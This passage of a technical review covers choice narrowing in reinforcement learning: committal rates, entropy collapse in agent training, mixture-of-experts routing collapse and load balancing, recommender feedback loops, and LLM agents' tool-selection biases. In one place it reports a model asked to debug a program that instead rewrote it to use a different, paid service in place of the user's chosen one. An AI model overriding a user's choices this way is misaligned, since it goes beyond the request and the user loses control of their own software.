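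In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) generalised the finding with a quantity they call the committal rate. If an agent draws the same option at each of t steps, the committal rate for that option is the largest power α for which the combined probability of all the other options shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵅ. They prove that a method is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse option.

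The limit on the committal rate is 1 because an agent that commits faster may never try the neglected option. If that option's probability at step t is 1/t, the chance that the agent has still not drawn it by step T is 1/T, which goes to zero. If the probability instead halves at each step, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, the agent has a 29% chance of never drawing it. Plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain, and it converges to the best option. Natural policy gradient has an infinite committal rate and a positive probability of failing to converge to the best option.

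Mei and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a method with no outside information about which option is best can either be certain to find it, converging no faster than 1/t, or converge faster and sometimes fail. Repeating the run reduces the risk. If each run fails 22% of the time, three independent runs all fail only about 1% of the time. The theorems assume noiseless rewards, which Mei and colleagues call a significant limitation. The guarantee for plain policy gradient also doesn't cover any particular length of training. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, plain policy gradient with a negative baseline could also remain stuck near the worse option.

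### From the two-channel model to a language model

These theorems mostly concern policies with a separate score for each option, and neither the guarantee nor the failures carry over directly to language models. Mei and colleagues note that popular algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) derive from natural policy gradient, and they use the theory to explain why results vary so much with the random seed. Their explanation is an interpretation, since the theorems do not cover everything these algorithms do.

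Group-relative training uses the group's mean reward as its baseline, which prevents the runaway preference for a worse option that Chung and colleagues produced with b = −1. When a group uses only the worse channel, the update has no net effect on the probability of choosing that channel, so the policy doesn't learn to leave it.

PPO and the group-relative methods also use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%, in one round of updates. At that pace, a channel could still climb from 1% to 50% in about 22 rounds if every round included successful uses of it. A shortage of samples therefore usually holds back a neglected channel more than clipping does.

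Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from. With two channels whose rewards differ by D and a penalty of strength β, the best attainable policy multiplies the starting odds of the better channel by exp(D/β). If D = 0.1 and the agent starts from an even split, the better channel ends at 73% when β = 0.1 and at more than 99.99% when β = 0.01. The penalty prevents near-exclusive use only when it is about as strong as the difference in reward. It can also keep the agent from using a better channel that it rarely used at the start. If that channel starts at 1%, a penalty of β = 0.1 limits it to 2.7%, however long training lasts.

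Shared parameters make a bigger difference. A language model has no separate score for each tool and question, so what it learns about a database on one question can carry over to others. This can bring a neglected channel back into use, but it can also keep the policy on a worse one. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies four options with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, where each option's score depends on its description and two shared parameters. In one version, training reaches the best option from any starting point. After the options worth 8 and 7 swap descriptions, training from some starting points never reaches the best option, even with exact gradients and no sampling noise. Training is guaranteed to succeed if some setting of the shared parameters ranks the options in order of reward and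 certain technical conditions also hold. The ranking condition is hard to check for a language model with billions of parameters.

### Entropy measured during training

Researchers who train language models usually track narrowing through token entropy. The 2025 paper *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* defines token entropy as the uncertainty of the model's choice at each token, averaged over sampled responses. This measure is only loosely related to the choice of channel, because a tool's name takes up a few tokens in a response that may run to thousands. Token entropy can therefore fall while the agent's mix of tools stays the same. Arigbabu proposes a measure closer to the behaviour at issue, trajectory entropy, which is computed over whole sequences of steps such as search, read and answer.

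Entropy often falls quickly. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes this happening in preliminary runs of a reasoning model, where early collapse generally went with worse test results. An entropy bonus of 0.005 instead of 0.001 slowed the fall and improved test performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy also fell, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of one run. If those figures use natural logarithms, the effective number of choices per token dropped from 1.21 to 1.07.

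A fall in entropy can also be a sign of successful learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance rose predictably as entropy fell, along an exponential curve. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, therefore counts a lasting fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. It argues that in a task with more than 75 tool interactions, one early low-entropy decision can settle which evidence source the agent trusts for the rest of the task. This is not a measurement of how such agents divide their calls among sources.

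How quickly entropy falls depends on training details unrelated to the channels. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why GRPO, the standard group-relative method, loses entropy while two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, tend to preserve it. It also finds that the choice between two 16-bit number formats affects entropy. Two teams could therefore train agents on the same tools and tasks and get different degrees of narrowing.

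Entropy doesn't always keep falling, either. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy fell at first, as the agents learned to produce valid actions in the required format, then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided. The researchers attribute the rises to shared parameters. The model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts were so similar that an update against the failures also made the successes less likely. During the rises, the agents repeated sentences more often and picked product attributes that weren't on the page, so the extra entropy wasn't useful exploration.

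Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that entropy can stay high even when an agent's reasoning stops depending on the input. The agent writes varied text for each problem, but the text would suit any of them equally well. They measured this dependence by estimating the mutual information between the input and the reasoning. Their best estimate correlated with final task performance at +0.39, while the entropy measures correlated with it at between −0.11 and −0.14. They trace the problem to prompts whose attempts all earn similar rewards. The reward then provides little training signal, and the KL penalty and entropy bonus, which act the same way on every input, dominate the update. An agent that spread its calls over several tools regardless of the question would have a similar problem.

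### Costs, credit and practice

Other pressures can push an agent towards one channel even when it samples well. The simplest is a penalty for extra calls. If the better channel needs an extra call and the reward deducts 0.05 for it, a gap of D = 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 and recovery takes twice as long. If the deduction is above 0.1, the gradient pushes the agent towards the other channel.

In the genomic experiments, Liu and colleagues deducted 0.05 from the reward for each tool used. A right answer scored 2 more than a wrong one, so using a tool increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. After four passes through the data, the policy used 1.19 tools per question, compared with 2.19 when the reward counted only correctness. Peak accuracy was slightly higher with the deduction, 51.2% against 49.2%, but each figure comes from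 a single run and the runs had different starting weights. Using fewer tools also left the answering model with fewer independent results to compare.

An agent can also abandon a tool when the reward doesn't penalize using it. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could zoom in on parts of an image while answering questions about spatial relationships. The fraction of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20% to about 2% within 80 steps, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. A penalty on length can't fully explain the drop, because the training method already corrected for a known preference for short responses and excluded attempts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as failures.

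The abandoned tool had still been somewhat useful. An agent that could never zoom reached 58.1%, and Kim and colleagues suggest that early zooming helped the other agent learn to answer without it. Adding a reward for tool use led to constant zooming but only marginal gains in accuracy.

A call's contribution to the outcome is harder to measure than the resources it uses, because an outcome reward reinforces useless calls along with useful ones. Similarly, a reward shared by an orchestrator's subagents reinforces those that didn't help along with those that did. On average, this doesn't favour a useless call if some attempts omit it and succeed equally often. But once every attempt begins with a web search, there are no attempts without one for comparison, and the habit persists unless the reward penalises calls.

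Practice can reverse the ranking of two channels. Say the research agent is right 70% of the time with web search and 65% with the paper database, because it hasn't yet learned to write good database queries. With enough practice, it would reach 75% with web search and 85% with the database. But training shifts calls to web search because it has the higher success rate at the start. The agent then improves to 75% with web search and stays at 65% with the database, so the gap grows from five points to ten. More attempts per task wouldn't correct the choice, because each comparison is already accurate for the agent's current skills.

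## Routing collapse in mixture-of-experts networks and recommender systems

An agent gets better at using a tool by practising with it, and the tools it neglects then look worse by comparison. The effect is stronger in a mixture-of-experts network because the experts themselves improve with use. Engineers have known since at least 2013 that such networks can come to rely on a few experts, and they have tried many remedies. Recommender systems can narrow in a similar way through their users' clicks and purchases. Neither system is an agent choosing among outside tools, so both provide evidence only by analogy.

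### How a few experts take over

For each token, a mixture-of-experts layer runs only the k experts that the router scores highest and adds up their outputs, weighted by their routing probabilities. A model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes models with up to 137 billion parameters. The drawback is that each expert learns only from the tokens it receives.

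Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tends to end up always giving large weights to the same few experts. Favoured experts train faster and improve, so the router selects them more often. Eigen and colleagues had described the same loop in 2013 and used a hard constraint early in training to prevent it. Shazeer and colleagues instead added random noise to the scores before the router picks the top k experts, so that lower-ranked experts are sometimes selected, and combined this with the balancing losses described below.

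*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the loop with a small example. The data points lie along two straight lines, and the router can send each point to one of three modules, each of which fits a single line. At the start, two of the modules happen to fit very badly, so nearly all the points go to the third, which learns a compromise between the two lines. The best solution would use one module for each line, but reaching it would take a long period of exploration with poor rewards. The third module is the best available at each step, but the router's comparisons don't account for how good the others would become with training.

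Some routing networks train the router by reinforcement learning, which makes them a closer parallel to agents. Rosenbaum and colleagues point out another difficulty in these networks: a module that the router rarely uses for one kind of input may improve by training on another kind. The router's estimate of the module's value for the first kind doesn't reflect that improvement, so the estimate stays too low and the router may get stuck on its current choice. As remedies, researchers have tried rewarding variety, training the router and the modules in alternation, and routing by a task label instead of the input. The reward can also contribute to collapse, as it could in one early design that gave the router a bonus for reusing the same modules, to encourage sharing between tasks. Later work tried turning that bonus into a penalty.

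### Balancing the load

The usual remedy is to push the router towards even use. Shazeer and colleagues define an expert's importance as the sum of its routing weights over a batch of tokens, and add a penalty to the training objective:

importance loss = w × CV²

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the importances divided by their mean, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the n experts have shares sᵢ of the total importance, CV² equals n Σ sᵢ² − 1, so the loss penalises a rescaled Herfindahl index. The loss is zero for equal shares, and 1.445w for three experts with shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Experts with equal importance can still receive different numbers of tokens, since one may get a few with large weights and another many with small ones. Shazeer's group therefore added a second loss to balance the number of tokens per expert.

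*Switch Transformers* (2021) sends each token to a single expert and uses one combined loss:

balancing loss = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the loss. With perfectly even routing, the loss equals α. The fractions fᵢ come from counting, so they have no gradient, but the probabilities do. Training therefore pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to the tokens it gets. If one of three experts gets 90% of the tokens and the others get 5% each, the direct pressure on the busy expert's probability is 18 times as strong as on either of the others. After trying values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001, the developers chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main objective.

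The same system also limits how many tokens an expert can process. With 800 tokens, eight experts and a margin of 25%, each expert can take 125 tokens. If the router sends 400 tokens to the same expert, 275 of them skip the layer. With the balancing loss, typically fewer than 1% of tokens skipped it.

A balancing loss competes with the model's main objective. If it is weak, routing may collapse, and if it is strong, the model predicts text less well. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, avoid the extra loss by adding a bias bᵢ to each expert's score. After each training step, the bias moves by a small fixed amount u:

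bᵢ ← bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

The router picks the k experts with the highest biased scores but weights their outputs by the original scores. The bias therefore changes which experts the router picks without adding a gradient of its own. An update rate of u = 0.001 worked best. A rate of 0.0001 balanced the loads too slowly early in training, and 0.01 made them fluctuate later on.

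Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, found that the balancing loss makes a router's vectors for different experts more alike. The router holds one vector per expert and scores a token by how well it matches each vector. When an expert processes a token, the main objective moves both the expert's input weights and its router vector along the direction of that token, so the vector accumulates the directions of the tokens its expert has processed. The balancing loss, however, depends on the probabilities of all the experts, so it moves every router vector along the direction of every token.

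One study trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with the balancing loss and one with bias-only balancing, and measured the cosine similarity between router vectors, where 1 means the same direction. In three layers, the average similarity was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias. Averaged across those layers, similarity was nearly three times as high with the loss. The model trained with the balancing loss also used a separate loss that limits the size of the router's scores, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

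They also built a router with no learned weights. It keeps a running average of the tokens each expert has received and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are most similar to it, again with a bias to even out the loads. The table compares the methods. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Its values are comparable only within a study.

| Study | Balancing method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load above the average |
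|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| | Bias only | 9.50 | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| | Bias only | 7.92 | 4% |
| Ahrac and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Loss | 15.09 | 53% |
| | Bias only | 15.01 | 8% |
| | Running averages and bias | 15.40 | 4% |

In the study by Ahrac and colleagues, the loss made router vectors almost three times as similar but raised perplexity by only about 0.5%. Replacing the learned router with running averages of past traffic raised perplexity by only 2.6%, with the largest increase on rare tokens. Much of what a router learns may therefore be a record of its own earlier assignments. The test covered one configuration of one model size, and larger models may behave differently.

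### Collapse despite balancing

Balancing hasn't eliminated routing collapse in large models. Hernanz (2026) gathers several developers' reports in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses both a balancing loss and a bias, yet the busiest expert in its first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. In the typical layer, the figure stayed near 1.2. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1, which uses a balancing loss, experts began to collapse at around 450 billion tokens, one layer after another, until training broke down.

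The case closest to agent training is the language model MiMo-V2.6. During reinforcement learning, the busiest expert in one layer reached 16 times its fair share, and the developers then froze the router. This change was in the choice among the model's internal experts, so it doesn't show that the model's use of outside tools narrowed.

Hernanz also tested part of the standard explanation. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, experts that receive more tokens tend to get larger updates. In a small model with 32 experts, four of them active per token, the correlation between token count and update size was 0.38 with AdamW but only 0.02 with Muon, a newer algorithm. Hernanz expected this to weaken the loop and make the router's preferences more even, but in the first mixture-of-experts layer, the gap between the largest and smallest bias needed to balance the load rose from 0.084 with AdamW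 to 0.194 with Muon.

The inputs to that layer's router explain much of the early imbalance. Under Muon, these inputs shared a common direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 instead of 0.07, so every token favoured the same experts. The bias could change the gap between two experts by only 0.002 per step, so a gap of 0.8 took at least 400 steps to build. In the meantime, the busiest expert averaged four to seven times its fair share, and the maximum possible was eight. Subtracting the average input removed this overload over the first 3,000 steps and barely changed the model's loss. Some other configurations needed large biases without such a shared direction, so it can't be the only cause.

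A router can therefore still strongly prefer a few experts when loads are balanced across all of them. If it scores one expert 0.1 higher than another on every token, adding a bias of −0.1 to the first expert's score equalises their loads, but the underlying preference remains, and the imbalance would return if the bias were removed.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters*, describe a collapse caused by information missing from the router's input. They added a router and five small experts on top of pretrained models that forecast data such as electricity use and weather. The pretrained models first rescale each stretch of data to the same mean and variance, so a calm period and a volatile one look much more alike. The router's input was the models' internal representations, which are computed after this rescaling. When part of the pretrained model was also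 being trained, the router's entropy fell to zero in 7 of 12 configurations. In one example that the paper traces, this took about 40 steps. With the rescaling turned off, average entropy on three datasets was 0.66 to 1.32, equivalent to using 1.9 to 3.7 experts equally.

The proposed remedy lets the router read the raw data while the experts still read the processed version. Giving the original router raw data raised its entropy to 1.41–1.57 in all 12 configurations, equivalent to 4.1–4.8 effective experts. Across 720 runs with the standard remedies, including balancing losses, the best setting reduced forecasting error by only 10.9%, and an excessively strong balancing loss raised it by 67.7%.

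Phan and colleagues also freeze the pretrained model, which removes a source of feedback. When that model is trained, the favoured expert's gradients reshape the shared representation to suit that expert, increasing its lead. But their results suggest that the missing information mattered more than this feedback. With a frozen model and the original router, entropy on the same three datasets was still only about 0.5 to 0.6. With raw data, training half of the model's layers raised the error on one electricity dataset only from 0.690 to 0.749. The repaired system still did much worse than a simple linear forecaster trained from scratch, whose error on that dataset was 0.416.

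An agent can face the same obstacle. Suppose a news archive is reliable only for events before 2025, but neither the tool's description nor the question gives any dates. The agent then can't learn when to use the archive, and a bonus for variety would only make it call the archive at random.

### How a suppressed expert recovers

The two-channel softmax model predicts that a neglected channel's recovery time grows in inverse proportion to its starting probability. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, derive the same result for two experts and extend it to more. In slightly simplified notation, a suppressed expert's probability p changes at the rate

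dp/dt = p(1 − p)² [C + p(1 + W)Δ]

Δ is the suppressed expert's advantage over the weighted average of the others. W is the sum of the squares of the others' relative shares. C is a covariance, which is positive when the experts with larger shares perform worse. With only two experts, C is 0 and W is 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

A steady positive C makes recovery much faster, because recovery time then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% adds a fixed delay rather than multiplying the wait by ten. The suppressed expert can rise even without an advantage of its own, because the favoured expert loses probability to the others as it fails.

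A third expert can therefore help a suppressed one, but the help may not last. Suppose the suppressed expert has 1% of the probability, and the remainder is split 90% to the favourite and 10% to a rival. The rival and the suppressed expert are both better than the favourite by 0.1. C is then 0.0072 and the other term in the brackets is 0.0016, so most of the recovery comes from the favourite's decline. Once the rival has 70% of the remainder and the favourite 30%, C is −0.0084, and the rival's growth lowers the suppressed expert's probability even though the two are equally good.

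How fast the experts learn also affects how long concentration lasts. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where all experts train towards one target, slow expert learning lets the router concentrate heavily for any fixed length of time. But if the experts learn at any positive rate, the router eventually settles with all expert probabilities above zero, because the error that drives the router disappears before any of them reaches zero. This limits the self-reinforcing loop, at least in that model, but doesn't show whether the final probabilities are large enough to be useful.

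They then tested recovery in a small language model trained on news articles in several categories. The model had six layers with eight experts per layer, two active per token, and no balancing loss. In each test they lowered one expert's average probability to between 0.5% and 4%, then continued training two copies of the model on identical data. One copy trained normally. In the other, they took the news category where the suppressed expert was most used and removed the difference between the updates that expert and its main competitor received from it. They counted the expert as recovered if its average probability was at least 5% at two checks in a row, 64 steps apart.

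Removing that signal delayed recovery by an average of 44 steps over 16 random seeds (95% interval 31 to 58). With a limit on how many tokens each expert could take, the average delay was 59 steps over eight seeds (95% interval 40 to 81). The averages count runs that hadn't recovered by step 1,024 as taking 1,024 steps. Recovery in normal training took an average of 796 steps without the limit and 811 with it, so removing the signal lengthened recovery by only 6% to 7%. Being better for a recognisable kind of input does help a neglected expert return, but most of the recovery time was present even in normal training.

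### Recommender systems

A recommender system ranks songs, films or products for each user, and learns from records of what people clicked, bought or played. People mostly click what they see, so each ranking shapes the data for the next one. If a system shows item A to 900 people and item B to 100, and 10% of viewers click each, A gets 90 clicks and B gets 10. A system that ranks by clicks will then show A even more, although the two are equally appealing. Dividing clicks by displays would correct this error, but not for an item that nobody has seen.

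Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the human part of this loop in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. One randomly chosen group saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the other participants among eight separate worlds, where people also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

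Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. They also made success harder to predict, since different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of downloads. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's success in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Watts later wrote in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007) that one song ranked 26th of 48 on quality came first in one world and 40th in another.

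A simple model shows how much early luck can matter. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In the long run, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one song ends up with more than 90% of the downloads. If both songs start with ten downloads, each one's final share lies between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases, so ten early trials of each option remove most of the risk of extreme concentration.

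Salganik and Watts also studied recovery, in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). In an experiment with 12,207 participants, they reversed the displayed popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The reversal also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced the total number of downloads.

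In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated users whose true preferences were known. They compared random and ideal recommendations with those based on popularity, item content, social ties and patterns across users. When systems trained on behaviour that earlier recommendations had influenced, users' choices became more alike than their preferences justified. Users lost some benefit as a result, some more than others. The feedback loop also changed how consumption was distributed across items.

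In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues model users' interests as changing too. For example, a user with interest μ in an item might click on it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ). Each click raises μ by 0.1, and each display without a click lowers it by 0.1. On the average path, an item that starts at μ = 0.1, a click probability of 52.5%, reaches 95% after 75 displays, while one that starts at 47.5% falls to 5%. A small initial difference thus becomes a strong preference, and a recommender that correctly predicts the user's current interest can speed up the change. Jiang and colleagues found that continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items slowed it. Their results come from theory and simulation, and depend on how they assume interests respond to recommendations.

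A language model can bring popularity bias into recommendation without ever seeing a platform's click logs, because its training text contains more about famous films than obscure ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*, found that the models they tested could be biased by an item's popularity and by its position in the prompt. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, found less popularity bias in a simple language-model recommender than in traditional systems on a film task, even without measures to reduce it. The findings are compatible, since the second study compares language models with systems that learn directly from clicks. Both studies tested finished models that are now several generations old. Neither followed a recommender through repeated training on its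 users' responses, so they don't show whether the bias would grow.

### How far the analogies reach

Most external tools lack the strongest part of the mixture-of-experts loop, because their quality doesn't depend on whether one agent uses them. The agent does get better at using a tool with practice, so a weaker version of the loop remains. The full version could return when developers train an orchestrator and its subagents together, because a subagent that gets few tasks then learns little, like an expert that the router rarely selects.

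The two systems also learn differently. In a typical mixture-of-experts layer, gradients reach the router through the weights on the selected experts' outputs, so every token provides detailed information. An agent making a tool call usually learns only from the reward for the whole attempt. The agent also has much less data. In Hernanz's models, an expert with its fair share received 8,192 tokens per step, enough to measure its load accurately at every step, even though the bias could take hundreds of steps to correct a large imbalance. An agent that makes eight attempts at a question may never call a neglected tool. Sampling is therefore probably a worse problem for the agent than for the router.

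Equal load is also a poor target for tools, because they differ from the start. Experts begin nearly interchangeable and can specialise in whatever they receive, so it is sensible to give each 1/N of the load. If three tools are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time on a set of questions, an agent that makes one call per question is right 90% of the time with the best tool and 83.3% of the time with equal use. A balancing loss copied from mixture-of-experts training would penalise the agent for always using the best tool. Requiring a minimum number of trials for each tool would address the lack of evidence and reduce accuracy less than equal use would.

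Like agents, and unlike mixture-of-experts networks, recommender systems usually choose among options that are outside the system and that they seldom train. But their feedback comes from people, whose choices depend on what they see and on what others have chosen. When an agent trains on questions with known answers, a false reply from the source it uses most is still marked wrong, however often the agent has used that source. The recommender loop applies more directly when developers train agents on user ratings or on logs of earlier agents. If users come to trust a familiar source and rate its answers higher, the agent is rewarded more for using it. Logs from an agent that rarely used a database would contain little evidence about that database, however good it was.

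Even where balancing works, the experts may not differ in substance. *RouterInterp* took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert and sorted them all into about 50 groups by meaning. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in one model and 10.8 in another, compared with about 16.6 expected by chance and 1 for a single coherent speciality. The paper argues that balancing may contribute to this scatter, because when a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to split similar tokens among different experts to keep the load even. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, likewise cautions that an even load doesn't necessarily indicate useful specialisation.

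Rosenbaum and colleagues mention a related failure in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses among learned sub-policies called options. The agent may use only one option, or all the options may end up doing the same thing. In the second case, the usage figures can look healthy even though the agent has no real choice. An agent that divides its calls evenly among three subagents built on the same model could have a similar problem. Experts in one network also share their training data and objective, so load balancing doesn't prevent them from making the same mistakes, nor does it test whether their outputs are true.

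## Which tools agents choose

An agent's tools often come from unrelated companies, unlike the experts in one network, which are trained together. The agent usually sees only each tool's name, description and parameters. Some researchers study how agents choose from this information by offering already trained models several tools that do the same job. Others train an agent and record how its tool use changes.

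### Equivalent tools, unequal shares

*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven finished models on ten groups of five tools. The tools came from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and the five in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or translating text. Each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could handle. Each model saw every request five times, with the tool list rotated so that each tool came first once, and made at most one call each time.

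The study measures bias as the distance between a model's actual shares and equal shares:

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is tool i's share of the calls. The result is the fraction of calls that would have to move to make the shares equal. Blankenstein and colleagues calculate it once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then average the two.

With five tools, a model that always picked the same one would score 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, because the rotation moves that tool through every position. A model that always picked the first tool listed would score 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions. Both average 0.4, so the combined scores below are closer to complete fixation than they look.

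| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

The scores also give an upper bound on a favourite's share of calls. With five tools, no tool's share can exceed 0.2 + δ, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent at most 57% of its calls, on average, to its favourite tool in each group, and DeepSeek sent at most 70% to its favourite position.

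The groups behind these averages differed widely. The models relied heavily on a single tool to convert addresses into coordinates, but spread their calls more evenly when identifying languages. A tool's position in the list mattered more where no tool clearly dominated. Shuffling the list evens out the effect of position but doesn't remove a preference for a particular tool. Five of the models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B) tended to favour the same tools, so a developer who switched between them might not spread the calls much.

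Equal shares are the right standard only if the tools are equally good. The researchers judged equivalence from the tools' descriptions, using GPT-4 and then a manual check, and didn't compare the accuracy of the replies. Some of the tools chosen most often may therefore have been better. The models couldn't have learned which tools were better during the test, but they might have learned a service's reputation from their training text.

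The strongest predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but the correlation was only 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini. A regression on seven tool features explained less than 40% of the variation for every model. Scrambling the description of Gemini's most popular tool in each group moved 42% of its calls on average. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools reversed their ranking in one group and had almost no effect in another. A provider could exploit this sensitivity by rewording its tool's description.

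When the researchers removed nearly all the meaning from the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, the models' choices became less even. The models therefore have preferences that the visible text doesn't explain.

Exposure during pretraining explains part of the pattern. Blankenstein and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of extra text that repeatedly mentioned one language identification tool. The tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the text and to 12.8% by the end, still below the 20% that an equal split would give. The experiment shows that training can cause a preference, though it used next-word prediction, not reinforcement learning.

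In the proposed fix, a small model lists the suitable tools and the system picks one of them at random. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed 11% of the suitable ones.

Choosing tools at random lowers accuracy when one tool is better than the others, as equal use did in the earlier example. Each answer also still depends on a single call, so the agent has no second reply to compare it with. If one of five tools starts returning false results, about a fifth of the answers will depend on that tool.

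### Reuse and services written into code

That benchmark used independent requests, whereas real conversations have many turns. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that an agent's earlier tool choices lead it to reuse the same tools. This happens even when other exchanges come in between, and it can make the agent select the wrong tool. The proposed remedy is to find the neurons that contribute to the bias and perturb a small fraction of them.

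Total shares can hide both this reuse within a conversation and dependence on one tool for each type of task. The study tested models within a conversation, where their weights don't change, so the reuse comes from the text of earlier turns, not further training.

An agent's tool use can be predictable without favoring one tool. *AutoTool* (2025) describes "tool usage inertia", the tendency for an agent's previous tool to largely predict its next one. For example, an agent that alternates between searching and opening pages is perfectly predictable but uses both tools equally. The AutoTool system saves computation by using a graph of past tool sequences to pick some tools without calling the language model. It also strengthens the links that worked before, so an agent could develop a habit during use even though the model's weights stay fixed.

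A model that writes software can build its preferred services into the program. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 17,014 programming prompts covering 30 kinds of application, and recorded which providers' services the code used. When the models wrote new code, the median Gini coefficient across models and applications was 0.80, on a scale from 0 (all providers used equally) to 1 (only one provider used). For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's service.

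The Gini figure alone doesn't imply that one provider dominates, since a model that split its choices evenly between two of ten providers would also score 0.80. The number of providers varied by application because Zhang and colleagues counted every provider that appeared in any model's answers. The speech recognition share, which came from prompts that asked for open-source services, is easier to interpret.

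The models also replaced services that users had already chosen. In the case that prompted the study, one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free tool for processing speech, and the model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. Prompts designed to reduce bias made such replacements less common but didn't eliminate them. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact shares may not hold for current ones. The user's program calls these services, not the model, so the results are evidence about models' preferences among providers but only indirect evidence about which services an agent would call itself.

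### Training with an irrelevant cue

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning itself can teach an agent to choose a tool for a bad reason, by controlling what the agent saw in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agent had web search and a Python interpreter, and the reward depended only on the final answer. In each run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one kind. One cue, added to the factual questions, was a made-up source label that named a web index but contained no information about whether a question needed a search.

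Their definition of a spurious correlation has two conditions. For a question x, a cue a and a tool T:

π(T | x, a) ≫ π(T | x)

P(right | x, T) ≤ P(right | x, some other choice)

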